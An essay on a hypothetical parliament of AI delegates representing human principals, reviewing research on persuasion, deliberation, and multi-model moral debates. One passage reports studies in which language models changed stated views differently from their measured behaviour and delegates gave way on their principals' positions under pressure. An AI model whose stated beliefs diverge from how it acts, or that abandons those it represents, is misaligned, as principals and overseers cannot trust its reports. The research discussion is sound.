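Skill includes knowing which of several sound arguments a particular listener will care about, so two delegates with the same evidence may win different numbers of votes. A delegate that knows more is better at persuading others and is also harder to persuade. Lindell mentions studies in which people who knew less changed their opinions more. That may be reasonable, since they had more to learn, but it means the farmer's delegate is more likely to change sides if nobody has briefed it about forests.

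People think at roughly similar speeds, but software delegates might run on very different hardware. During a short break, one delegate might have time to prepare a separate reply to each of the other 99, while another could prepare only one. The slow delegate would often leave arguments unanswered even when it had good answers, and in Ding and Pivato's model, a group can go wrong because nobody answers the dissenters.

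People with higher social standing often speak more. A delegate has no social class, but others may still defer to it if they know it speaks for a famous scientist or leads a party of 40.

### Starting from shared beliefs

A speaker whose premises the audience already accepts has less to prove. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia model this in *Change My View* with evidence E that bears on a background belief M, which bears on the disputed claim P. Two people can have the same evidence and still disagree about P because they started with different opinions about M.

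Suppose P is the claim that clams suffer and M is the claim that they can sense injury. Two delegates agree that the chance of suffering is 70% if clams can sense injury and 10% if they can't, so for both of them

Pr(P) = 0.1 + 0.6 × Pr(M)

An advocate for the clams is 80% confident in M, and its listener is 20% confident. Both then learn of an experimental result that is twice as likely if clams can sense injury as if they can't. The advocate's confidence in M rises to 89% and the listener's to 33%, so their estimates of P become 63% and 30%. If the listener had started at 50% on M, it would have ended at 50% on P, and the gap between their estimates of P would have been 13 percentage points instead of 33.

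Freeborn and colleagues say that narrowing the initial gap reduces the final one proportionally. The reduction isn't quite proportional here, since halving the initial gap cut the final gap by 60%. They also suggest that a speaker can narrow the gap by conceding a point, but a concession by itself changes only the speaker's belief. If the advocate drops to 50% on M and the listener stays at 20%, the advocate ends up at 50% on P and the listener at 30%. They are closer only because the advocate gave ground, and the listener believes what it would have believed without the concession. To persuade the listener, a concession has to change something in the listener, such as how far it trusts the speaker. Freeborn and colleagues think empathy works this way.

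They tested the idea on 3,051 debates from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. A language model labelled the strategies in each reply, and a regression estimated how each strategy related to success. Conceding a point (+0.86) and showing empathy (+0.39) were the only significant positive predictors. Changing the subject (−0.48), challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and, more weakly, using logic and evidence (−0.16) were associated with failure.

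These figures don't show that concessions cause success. The analysis doesn't control for the topic or the length of the reply, and the labels don't distinguish good uses of evidence from bad ones. People may also concede more when they already agree with most of the post. In that case, though, their closeness to the poster's views would still be what helped them.

*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) examined closeness in values more directly on the same forum. A language model rated how far each person had endorsed or opposed 19 values, such as personal achievement. The main comparison covered 135 posts that had each produced both successful and unsuccessful conversations. Over the whole conversation, each additional standard deviation of distance between the two people's values was associated with about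 32% lower odds of a delta. Distance in the opening exchange had no significant association with the odds.

One explanation is that successful commenters gradually connect their argument to what the poster cares about. Another is that posters start to talk like the commenter once they are persuaded, since the later measure includes the posters' own later comments. A separate analysis avoids this problem by estimating each commenter's usual values from their other conversations. Commenters did slightly better with posters who already shared those values, and the odds of success were about 8% lower for each extra standard deviation of distance. But closeness doesn't seem to explain why some commenters are better persuaders in general, since those who earned the most deltas overall were no closer, on average, to the people they argued with.

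How similar a view is to others in a parliament depends on who else has seats. Suppose that in Kira's parliament every party's advocates can convert 20% of the delegates whose view resembles their own and 5% of the rest. The ten all-animals delegates have a view similar to that of 30 others, who count pigs but not clams. They convert six of these 30 and three of the other 60, which almost doubles their party. No other delegates have a view similar to that of the 20 who support the rule against pork, so those 20 convert four of the other 80 and grow by a fifth. Both parties would gain the same number of delegates whether or not clams suffer or eating pork is wrong.

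### The case against deliberation

*Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* explains that many deliberative democrats hold that each speaker's influence should match the strength of their reasons. By that standard, any influence a speaker gains from hardware, status or a prior advantage with the audience is a flaw in the debate.

Lynn Sanders argued in 1997 that real discussions fall far short of this. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) quotes her claim that if some kinds of people routinely speak more than others, "one democratic standard has fallen". She also thought that deliberation needs a commitment to equality in the wider society, a commitment that deliberation can't create and may weaken.

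Sanders and the philosopher Iris Young also objected to the rules of debate. Scudder (2015) writes that both argue that a rule permitting only rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, and excludes groups that communicate in other ways, such as through emotional speech. According to an essay in The American Prospect (1990), subordinate groups sometimes can't find the words for what they think, and when they do, they discover that nobody is listening. Deveaux points out that subordination in people's private lives carries over into political debate.

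The farmer might have this problem even with a loyal delegate. Much of her case for the valley may be what lambing is like in March, and a delegate that has to turn this into premises and a conclusion will lose most of it. The conservationist can cite a species count and so loses very little. A chair who bans emotional appeals to prevent manipulation may therefore favor the side that needs them least.

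Deliberative democrats can reply that Sanders and Young are relying on the deliberative ideal itself. If some people talk too much and others go unheard, the discussion has failed as deliberation, and the solution is to organise it better. Part of this dispute can be tested, because advocates such as James Fishkin claim that a well-designed forum can prevent inequalities in the wider society from distorting the debate.

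### Who moves whom in small groups

Fishkin's own format, the Deliberative Poll, provides the largest test. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public, send everyone balanced briefing materials, and assign people at random to small groups with a moderator. Participants question experts and give their opinions privately before and after the event. They don't have to reach a decision together.

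Records from 21 of these polls cover 372 groups and 139 issues, with 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. The group's average opinion moved towards the advantaged members' initial opinion in only 44.7% to 48.5% of cases, depending on whether "advantaged" meant male, better educated, richer or all three. If those members dominated, it would have done so in most cases. The largest average movement was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was away from the advantaged members' view. Three people in a group of 20 would produce that result by each moving a tenth of the scale. Individual opinions changed by about a fifth of the scale on average, so the small group movements weren't due to people keeping their original opinions.

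Karpowitz and colleagues found much more inequality in groups that had to make a decision. They put 470 people into 94 groups of five, and randomly varied the number of women and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. Each group discussed, without a moderator, how to redistribute money its members would earn later in the session. An equal share of the talking time would have been 20% per person.

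| Decision rule | Women in the group | Average man's share of the talk | Average woman's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% |
| Majority | 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% |
| Unanimity | 1 | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| Unanimity | 4 | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman talked for about 60% as long as the average man in her group. When the group had to decide unanimously, a lone woman came close to equal talking time, probably because the others needed her vote. But unanimity also helped a lone man, who talked for well over his share of the time.

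Members who talked more were also seen as more influential, receiving more votes when members privately named the most influential person in their group. No woman who was the only woman in a majority-rule group received the most votes. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant report in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that when women were few under majority rule, negative interruptions outweighed positive ones, and these women lost influence in their own eyes and in other people's.

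The two sets of results are compatible. Karpowitz and colleagues measured who seemed influential, not whose opinion won, and all of their participants were white and non-Hispanic. The Deliberative Polls had moderators and no common decision, so participants did not have to persuade one another. A moral parliament ends in a vote, so it is more like the groups Karpowitz and colleagues studied.

The polls would also miss inequality between skilled and less skilled speakers, which matters a great deal in a parliament. They compare men with women and rich with poor, but a gifted speaker can be any of these. If the best speakers were as often poor as rich, every group could follow its best speaker and the averages would still show no domination.

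### Language models arguing about blame

Delegates built from language models would have their own habits in debate. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave three older models 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models debated in pairs for up to four rounds and chose from five verdicts, such as "the poster is to blame" or "nobody is to blame". They were told to find the correct verdict and not to agree just for the sake of agreement.

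In one version, both models answered at the same time in each round. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash initially disagreed on 464 disputes. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six of them, and Gemini in 412. In 339 disagreements with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 31, and Claude in 282.

GPT-4.1 was the most deferential of the three models when they took turns, although it looks immovable in these debates. Each earlier speaker in a round who gave a particular verdict multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving the same one by about nine. The multiplier was about five for Gemini, and earlier speakers had almost no effect on Claude. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed within one round in nearly 90% of disputes when Claude spoke first, but in only 40% when GPT-4.1 did, which is less often than when neither could see the other's answer.

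Speaking order could decide the verdict in debates among all three models. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group reached GPT-4.1's usual verdict, clearing the author, in over 70% of disputes. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tracked which values the models adopted from each other. They counted a value as inherited if the opponent mentioned it in the first round, the model didn't, and the model invoked it after changing its verdict. Claude and Gemini often inherited GPT-4.1's concern for personal liberty. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, but when it did, it most often inherited empathy and understanding. Inheritance in this sense may not mean that a model's values changed, because a model that adopts a new verdict needs to justify it and may just borrow its opponent's reasons.

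A later OpenAI model was much easier to persuade in a different experiment. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired models that disagreed about moral dilemmas or about whether to answer a risky request. After debating, GPT-5 had changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the researchers measured what the models would do instead of what they said, the rates of change were nearly the same, at 40.6% for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A chair who asked delegates whether a debate had changed their minds could therefore be misled about how they would vote.

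Models may differ more in how easily they are persuaded than in how well they persuade. Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) found this in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, which tested eight models as both persuader and target in morally ambiguous cases. Two of the targets, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, abandoned their original choice almost half the time.

Personality matters too, even when the same model plays every part. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) assigned models personas that varied in age, gender, country, class, ideology and personality, and had them debate 131 dilemmas about relationships. Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Open and agreeable personas reached agreement more often, but the agreements that debates reached more often matched the initial answers of personas low in openness, agreeableness and extraversion. Dowding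 wants honest speakers to be willing to change their minds, but if only some delegates in a parliament are willing, those who are not may gain more influence.

None of these models had a principal, so the experiments can't show whether a model that changed its verdict had failed the person it represented. The models were also judging other people's disputes, most of which had no agreed answer. But the results suggest that a lot could depend on which model a designer chooses. If the farmer's delegate had run on Gemini 2.0 Flash and the conservationist's on GPT-4.1, with both speaking at once, the farmer's delegate would probably have given way on the valley. If the designer had swapped the models, the conservationist's delegate would probably have given way instead, even though the facts and what each principal wanted were the same.

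### Whether the better case wins

Unequal skill would matter less if the right side were easier to argue for. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about short stories. Two language models that could read the story defended different answers before a judge who couldn't. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, and 60% of the time with neither the debate nor the story. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive.

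Debaters could quote passages from the story, and a program confirmed for the judge that the quotations were real. This gave honest debaters an advantage, because even an eloquent debater has difficulty finding a passage that supports a wrong answer.

Similarly, persuasion has little effect on some moral questions because their answers are clear. In the ambiguous cases that Huang and colleagues used, a strong persuader changed the probability that Claude 3 Haiku would choose a given action by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.06 in cases with little ambiguity. There is also some evidence that people respond to good reasoning. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to the uptake of well-reasoned arguments, though the link depends on the definition of argument quality.

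Persuasion can also succeed where there is no correct answer. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation isn't true or false, so the amount raised shows how persuasive the systems were but not whether the donors had good reason to give.

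To find out whether skilled speakers win because they are right, we need to know how often they win when they are wrong. Suppose a speaker wins 90% of debates when it is right and 40% when it is wrong, and a listener thinks at first that it is equally likely to be either. If the speaker wins, the chance that it is right rises to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69

If the speaker wins 90% of debates whether it is right or wrong, winning is no evidence that it is right, and the chance that it is right stays at 50%. Khan and colleagues could estimate how often speakers won when they were right and when they were wrong because they had the correct answers. Nobody can do the same for debates about whether a forest is worth more than a family's way of life, because people don't agree on which side is right.

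The delegates can still check parts of a moral debate. They can find out whether clams have the nerves to feel pain, or whether a forest would reduce flooding, and more persuasive speakers might well make the assembly more accurate on these questions. They can also check whether a theory contradicts itself, as they did when someone asked about gelatine. But all four of Kira's theories might pass that test, and the delegates would still disagree about whose welfare counts. A delegate who wins many factual debates may earn the others' trust and keep it when the subject turns to values, even though its record on facts is not evidence that it is right about values.

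### Ten arguments against four

Suppose there are ten good arguments for turning the valley into forest and ten equally good ones for keeping the farm. The conservationist's delegate thinks quickly and presents all ten before the vote. The farmer's delegate has time to work out only four. Everything they say is true, relevant and sincere. A listener who gives each argument the weight it deserves will favour the forest by ten to four, although the full set of twenty arguments favours neither side.

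No one has manipulated this listener by any of the main accounts of manipulation. The conservationist's delegate hasn't bypassed the listener's reason, tricked it, pressured it or controlled the agenda. A clever listener might guess that the farmer's delegate ran out of time, but it wouldn't know how good the missing arguments were. Giving both sides more time would fix this case, but it wouldn't help a delegate who has plenty of time and argues badly.

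A small advantage can also grow. Suppose that in the parliament where A has 30 delegates, B has 45 and C has 25, A's advocates convert 5% of B's remaining delegates in each debate. After ten debates, B has about 27 delegates left and A has about 48. If each party's speaking time depends on its seats, A also gets more time with every convert, so B's losses may speed up. All of this could happen without any lie or threat that B could complain about.

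## The advantage of systematic moral theories in argument

Two delegates with equal skill, knowledge and speaking time can still be unequally persuasive, because some moral views are easier to defend in debate than others. The verdicts of a systematic moral theory follow from a few explicit principles. Utilitarianism has only one, that people should bring about the most welfare. The farmer's values don't follow from explicit principles. She learned them growing up in the valley, and they consist of habits, loyalties and judgements about particular cases that nobody has written down. Her delegate has to defend them in an assembly where speakers are supposed to win votes by giving reasons.

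### An argument about the valley

Suppose a motion would turn the valley back into forest. Twelve farming families would have to leave, and a town of 4,000 people downstream would flood less often. The farmer's delegate says these families have worked the land for 200 years and owe it to their grandparents and grandchildren to carry on. A utilitarian delegate replies that everyone's welfare counts equally, and that the forest would help the town more than it would hurt the families.

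The utilitarian has already gained an advantage by stating its premises, because listeners can see how the conclusion follows and can repeat the whole argument to others. The farmer's delegate hasn't said how long a family must work the land to have a claim on it, or how bad the floods would have to be to override that claim, so even a sympathetic listener can't check its reasoning in the same way.

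The utilitarian then asks what the farmer's delegate would say if the families had arrived only 20 years ago, or if the floods killed people instead of filling cellars. The utilitarian has answers ready because its principle covers any case. The farmer's delegate says that 20 years might be enough for some families, and that it would need to know more about the floods. This answer sounds hesitant, though it may be wiser. Covering every case is little evidence that a principle is correct, since a rule to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet also covers every case.

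Moral theories may be unable to answer some questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* retells Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied Paris who asked him whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or join the Free French. Sartre used the case to cast doubt on whether reasoning can settle such a question. A utilitarian could offer an answer by estimating the consequences, and an audience would probably find that more impressive than Sartre's doubt, whether or not the question had a right answer.

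Next, the utilitarian brings up the valley's history. The farmer's great-grandfather drained a marsh where other families had cut reeds for centuries, and the farmer is proud of him. If an old way of life has a claim to survive, the great-grandfather wronged the reed cutters. The farmer's delegate must now condemn him, give up the claim or find a difference between the two cases. It is much easier to accuse a customary view of inconsistency than a view that derives every verdict from one principle, because a customary view contains hundreds of separate judgements and the critic needs only two that conflict.

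The farmer's delegate suggests that the reed cutters were few and found other work. The utilitarian answers that the farmers are also few and could find other work. It says the assembly should vote for the forest if nobody can explain why farming deserves special protection. This puts the burden of explanation on the other side, although the utilitarian hasn't explained why only welfare matters.

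If the farmer's delegate asked for that explanation, the utilitarian might say that its principle is self-evident. Lerner and Leslie (2013) describe philosophers who think general principles can be self-evident but judgements about particular cases can't. When the two conflict, these philosophers side with the principle. On their view, the farmer's delegate can't claim that its judgement about the valley is self-evident.

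Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues for a stricter burden of proof. He thinks psychological research shows that moral beliefs are often mistaken, and that each one therefore needs support from something else the person believes. Hermann (2017) rejects this argument. Even if Sinnott-Armstrong is right, his demand applies to the principle about welfare as much as to the farmer's beliefs, so the utilitarian can't hold her to it without also meeting it.

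The utilitarian could also say that the farmer values farming only because she grew up on a farm. *Debunking Moral Beliefs* explains that this kind of argument shows at most that the person has no good grounds for her belief and should suspend judgement, not that the belief is false. A farmer's delegate that accepted the argument would therefore have no reason to adopt utilitarianism. But if it abstained, the farm would still lose a vote.

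### What a contradiction proves

The question about the marsh is fair. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, and the farmer may have been too easy on her great-grandfather. But finding one mistake in her values is far from enough reason to replace them with a theory.

Imagine that she has 50 moral convictions, each with a 95% chance of being right, and that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. The chance that all 50 are right is

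0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

The farmer is therefore almost certain to be wrong about something, and a patient opponent may well find the error. But on average, between 47 and 48 of her 50 convictions are right. Someone who relies on a single principle avoids contradictions, but if the principle is false, they lose their grounds for every verdict they drew from it. The farmer would do better to correct her opinion of the reed cutters than to replace all her convictions with one principle she has much less reason to trust.

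A utilitarian can reply that a moral theory's being systematic may be a sign of its truth as well as an advantage in debate. Scientists prefer a theory that explains many observations with few assumptions. Similarly, the single principle of utilitarianism explains why lying, theft and broken promises are usually wrong, and it would be strange if these judgements fitted it by coincidence. Systematic thinkers have also sometimes been right before most people. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, opposed cruelty to animals and the punishment of homosexuality in the eighteenth century, when custom supported both.

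This is a serious argument, but being systematic can't be enough to show that a theory is true. Ethical egoism also has a single principle that covers every case without contradiction, and it and utilitarianism can't both be true. A scientific theory gains support from being simple and also fitting the observations. A utilitarian who dismisses every contrary moral judgement as prejudice has thrown away the observations that could have counted against utilitarianism.

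### Counterexamples

Explicit principles are also easier to refute. The philosopher Derek Parfit's best-known objection to adding up welfare is that it implies the "repugnant conclusion": for any population of people with wonderful lives, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. This follows because enough tiny amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed total.

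The farmer's delegate could raise this with the utilitarian, who would have to accept the conclusion because a delegate for a fixed theory can't revise the theory. Nobody can construct an equally clear counterexample to the farmer's way of life, because she never claimed that a planner could use it to decide how many people should exist.

There is some evidence that a single counterexample can weaken people's belief in a principle. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, recruited 195 people online and had some of them judge a case in which a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Almost everybody thinks the surgeon shouldn't. Participants then rated how far they agreed that in life-or-death situations one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Those who had judged the surgeon's case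 agreed 0.79 standard deviations less than a control group. Among the 67 people who came back about six hours later, the gap was still 0.59 standard deviations.

In a second experiment, some participants rated the principle only after the delay, so they hadn't committed to an answer right after reading about the surgeon. When a random member of the control group was compared with a random reader of the surgeon's case, the control group member still agreed with the principle more 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

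About two thirds of the participants in each experiment didn't return for the second part, although their first ratings were similar to those of the people who did. It is also unclear what changed, because Horne and colleagues concede that some people may not have thought of killing when they first read "whatever means necessary". For them, the case may only have clarified what the principle implied.

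Horne and colleagues think the method works because it sets people's own beliefs against each other, whereas people can often dismiss outside evidence. If so, both sides can use the method. The question about the marsh has the same structure as the surgeon's case, except that it sets one of the farmer's judgements against another.

Ordinary reasons seem much less persuasive. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then gave them reasons for their own choice, for the other option or for both. People who read only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small, and in every condition people were more likely to keep their decision than to change it. They also rated the reasons on their own side more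 favourably. In later work, Stanley and others found that people who kept their positions often became more confident in them after considering many reasons for both sides.

Horne and colleagues used a sliding scale that could register a slight loss of confidence, while the people in the 2018 experiments had to reverse a decision. Some of them may have become less sure without changing their choice. The results therefore don't establish that principles give way more easily than judgements about cases, a conclusion that would favour the farmer.

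A longer course of argument can have more effect. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared 137 students taking an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton with 62 students who weren't. At the start and end of the semester, both groups rated the morality of practices such as eating meat and restricting immigration. The philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more than the other students' on a seven-point scale.

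Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more. Those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident but didn't change their views more than others. The students chose their own courses, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also measured how far views moved, not whether they moved towards utilitarianism. Even so, the result fits the argument about the valley, where the utilitarian gains most when listeners stop trusting judgements they can't derive from anything, because customary views depend almost entirely on such judgements.

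### Williams against ethical theory

Bernard Williams thought that philosophers had no right to demand that people derive their judgements from a theory. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argued against theories that supply a general test for whether ethical beliefs are correct. He thought that modern people have too few ethical ideas and should preserve the ones they have, whereas philosophers who propose such theories tend to assume that people have too many, some of which are probably prejudices.

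He was especially interested in ideas such as courage, treachery and gratitude. Calling someone treacherous both describes what they did and condemns it, and people who share a way of life can use such words accurately without a theory. If the farmer says that selling to a developer would betray her neighbours, other people in the valley know what she means and can tell her if she is wrong. A delegate who translates her claim into units of welfare leaves out most of what she said.

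Williams also explained why the demand for a theory seems reasonable. Modern governments must justify their decisions on grounds that they can state openly, since they act on behalf of strangers. He thought philosophers had taken this standard from public life and imposed it on personal life, where it often doesn't belong. In an earlier essay, he discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that if the man first has to work out that morality permits him to save his wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many".

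A difficulty for the farmer is that a parliament is part of public life. Her delegate is asking 4,000 strangers to put up with floods, and they are entitled to ask why. The delegate therefore still has to give reasons, but Williams's argument suggests that "we would be betraying our neighbours" can be a complete reason, and that other delegates shouldn't ignore it just because it doesn't follow from a general principle.

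Critics also worry that anti-theory, as philosophers call this position, protects bad customs. Suppose only sons inherit farms in the valley, and people defend this only by saying that families have always done it. A utilitarian who asks for a better reason helps the daughters. Williams accepted that people should criticise their practices, but thought they could do so using other ethical ideas they already had. The farmer might notice that her sister did half the work and got none of the land. That would be enough to condemn the custom, though people may not notice it until an outsider asks an awkward question.

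### People who run out of reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave a less flattering account of why people can't explain their moral judgements. With Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, he told people a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer argued with anyone who objected. When people mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many eventually said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was.

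Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding". The share of participants who thought that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from a quick feeling, and that people look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, the farmer's delegate may have nothing to say because the farmer's judgement was never based on a reason.

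Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, give a different explanation. They found that people tended not to believe the siblings' actions were harmless, which gave these people a reason for their judgement, but the interviewer wouldn't accept it. Others may have thought that incest is wrong even if it hurts no one. That is also a reason, but an interviewer who recognises only harm won't count it. Royzman and colleagues could lead participants into showing all the usual signs of dumbfounding, but the participants later took back their admissions. After accounting for participants' beliefs about harm and their moral standards, Royzman and colleagues estimated the rate of genuine dumbfounding at about zero.

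Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, add that an act can be wrong because it was risky, even if it turned out well. Most people would condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. Among 238 people who read a version in which Julie and Mark are cousins, those who thought harm had been more likely condemned them more strongly (a correlation of 0.64). In a second group, disgust predicted condemnation better than perceived risk did (correlations of 0.80 and 0.61), so feelings may still matter a great deal. But drawing people's attention to possible harms made their judgements harsher, which is hard to explain if people come up with reasons only after they have judged. May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, argues more generally that reasoning has a foundational role in moral thought.

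Both the interviewer in Haidt's experiment and the utilitarian in the valley rejected every reason that didn't fit their own standard. The farmer's delegate might say that the land has a claim on the family, and then fall silent when the utilitarian replies that land has no welfare. The silence would show that the delegate can't defend the farm in utilitarian terms, but it never claimed that it could.

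### Refusing an argument one can't answer

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) goes further and defends people who refuse to accept an argument even when they can't find anything wrong with it. The essay starts with a friend's complaint that he couldn't hire people who had the basic skill of believing valid arguments. Alexander came to think that most people are better off without that skill.

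His reason came from reading unorthodox books about ancient history. Each book convinced him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He also found several authors equally convincing even though they contradicted each other. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, so finding an argument convincing gave him no reason to believe it, and he went back to trusting the experts.

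A listener can also suspect a false premise without being able to say which one it is. Suppose an argument for clearing the valley has four independent premises, each of which seems 90% likely to the farmer's delegate. The chance that all four are true is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

If the argument is valid, the conclusion should be at least 66% likely. But before hearing it, the delegate was 95% sure that the conclusion was false. These two opinions are inconsistent, and logic alone doesn't determine which one the delegate should revise. The delegate may reasonably decide that one of the premises is less certain than it seemed.

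A slaveholder could have used Alexander's policy to dismiss every abolitionist he met, and the village could use it to go on disinheriting daughters. The policy also leaves people with whatever they happened to believe first. Alexander could rely on the consensus of archaeologists about ancient history, but no comparable group of experts agrees about whether a forest is worth more than a way of life. Refusal makes more sense as a way to gain time. If the farmer's delegate still can't answer the argument after a month, with help from other people who share her values, its refusal is much less reasonable than it was on the first afternoon.

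### Why groups sound more utilitarian

If systematic arguments tend to win, groups that discuss moral dilemmas should become more utilitarian. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) argues that they do. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) reports the experiments in detail. In the first, 73 people in 16 groups read stories in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit more people. In one story, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would end a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs.

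Participants first rated 16 such decisions privately, from 1 for unacceptable to 7 for totally acceptable. They then discussed eight of them for up to three minutes each and agreed on a rating, before rating all 16 privately again. The odds of a more approving rating were about 1.4 times as high in the group as in private. But the second private ratings were no higher than the first, even for the decisions the group had discussed. If good arguments had convinced people, some of the change should have lasted.

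Keshmirian thinks groups find it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule, and tested this in a second experiment with 70 people in 15 online groups:

| Stage | Average approval (1–7) | Reported stress |
|---|---|---|
| First private ratings | 3.87 | Highest |
| Group ratings | 4.11 | Lower |
| Second private ratings | 4.01 | Lowest |

Stress fell between the first two stages, which fits the explanation, but the last stage doesn't fit it well. If lower stress were enough to make people more utilitarian, approval should have been highest at the end. Keshmirian suggests that the calming effect of the discussion carried over. People may also have relaxed as they got used to the task, since everyone went through the stages in the same order. The second private ratings didn't differ significantly from either earlier set, so this experiment can't rule out that some people were persuaded.

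Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used a statistical model to try to separate three ways groups might differ from individuals: caring more about consequences, caring less about moral rules, or being less reluctant to act. They found only the first difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that groups are more comfortable with breaking rules, since that should have appeared as less concern for the rules. Groups may instead focus on consequences because these are easier to talk about in a short discussion. That would give systematic theories an advantage, but the model can't test this explanation because it doesn't show what anyone said.

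Discussion doesn't always favour utilitarianism. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* reports an experiment in what its subtitle calls an interdependent culture. Utilitarian judgements made up 52.9% of the total when people answered by intuition, 43.7% after they deliberated alone, and 37.0% after a group discussion. If systematic arguments persuaded people because of their form, they should have done so in this experiment too.

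Groups of language models behave more like the German groups, though possibly for different reasons. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge dilemmas alone, then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies talked for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgement. In dilemmas where someone must harm a person directly, such as pushing one man to his death to save five, the odds of a more approving rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. In dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, ratings did not change significantly. With GPT-4.1, the effect appeared only in groups of three.

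Keshmirian and colleagues also analysed what the models wrote. Features that make people more utilitarian, including abstract language and less emotion, didn't explain the change. Groups of one model, Llama 3.3, even became more accepting of some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which no utilitarian argument would recommend. Every member of a group was a copy of the same model, so no member represented a rival view.

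The experiments on groups therefore don't show that utilitarian arguments are more persuasive than others. The first human experiment is better evidence that people agree in a group to things they don't accept in private. Lower stress is a plausible but unproven explanation. A designer should still take that result seriously, because a parliament's decisions depend on how delegates vote together, not on what they would say alone afterwards.

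### When the advantage is legitimate

A delegate for a systematic theory uses its advantage fairly when it points out a mistake that the other side's principal would recognise. The question about the marsh is fair if the farmer would agree that she had been unfair to the reed cutters. The question about daughters is fair if she already believes that people who do the work deserve a share of the land. In both cases the utilitarian has helped her to apply her own values, even if it hoped to win votes by doing so. It is also fair for the utilitarian to persuade her of its own principle, if she finds the principle convincing once she has seen what it implies about the surgeon and the repugnant conclusion.

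The advantage is illegitimate when the assembly treats a missing explanation as a refutation. One test is whether a delegate for a different theory could have won with the same moves. An egoist could also have stated one principle, answered every hypothetical question, pointed out the contradiction about the marsh and demanded to know what was special about farming. If those moves alone were enough to convert the farmer's delegate, an egoist could have used them to convert it to egoism, so the conversion is no evidence for utilitarianism.

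The benefit to the 4,000 people in the town is different, because an egoist couldn't have used it and the farmer may well care about it. Listeners who change their votes because of the floods have responded to a reason. Before changing their votes because the farmer's delegate said "I don't know", listeners should ask the utilitarian why only welfare matters, since it may not have much of an answer either.

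## What would count as capture

Capture is a gain in one view's influence that comes from its advocates' rhetorical power rather than from reasons the losing principals would accept. Manipulation, by contrast, is something a speaker does to a listener, and it can happen without changing any votes. To identify capture, the chair has to know why votes changed and whether the losing principals, who may not have been present, would accept those reasons.

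### Four ways to lose 20 delegates

In each of these cases, A's 30 delegates convert 20 of B's 45, as before, and each convert represents one person.

| | Capture | No capture |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | A's advocates present one experiment as if it were three. When the 20 principals learn about this, they still prefer B. | A's advocates invent a deadline to hurry the delegates. The 20 principals consider A's case at leisure and find it convincing. |
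| **No manipulation** | A's advocates think faster and make ten good arguments while B's make four. When the 20 principals hear the six arguments that B's advocates missed, they still prefer B. | A's advocates make a clear argument that any competent speaker could have made. The 20 principals find it convincing too. |

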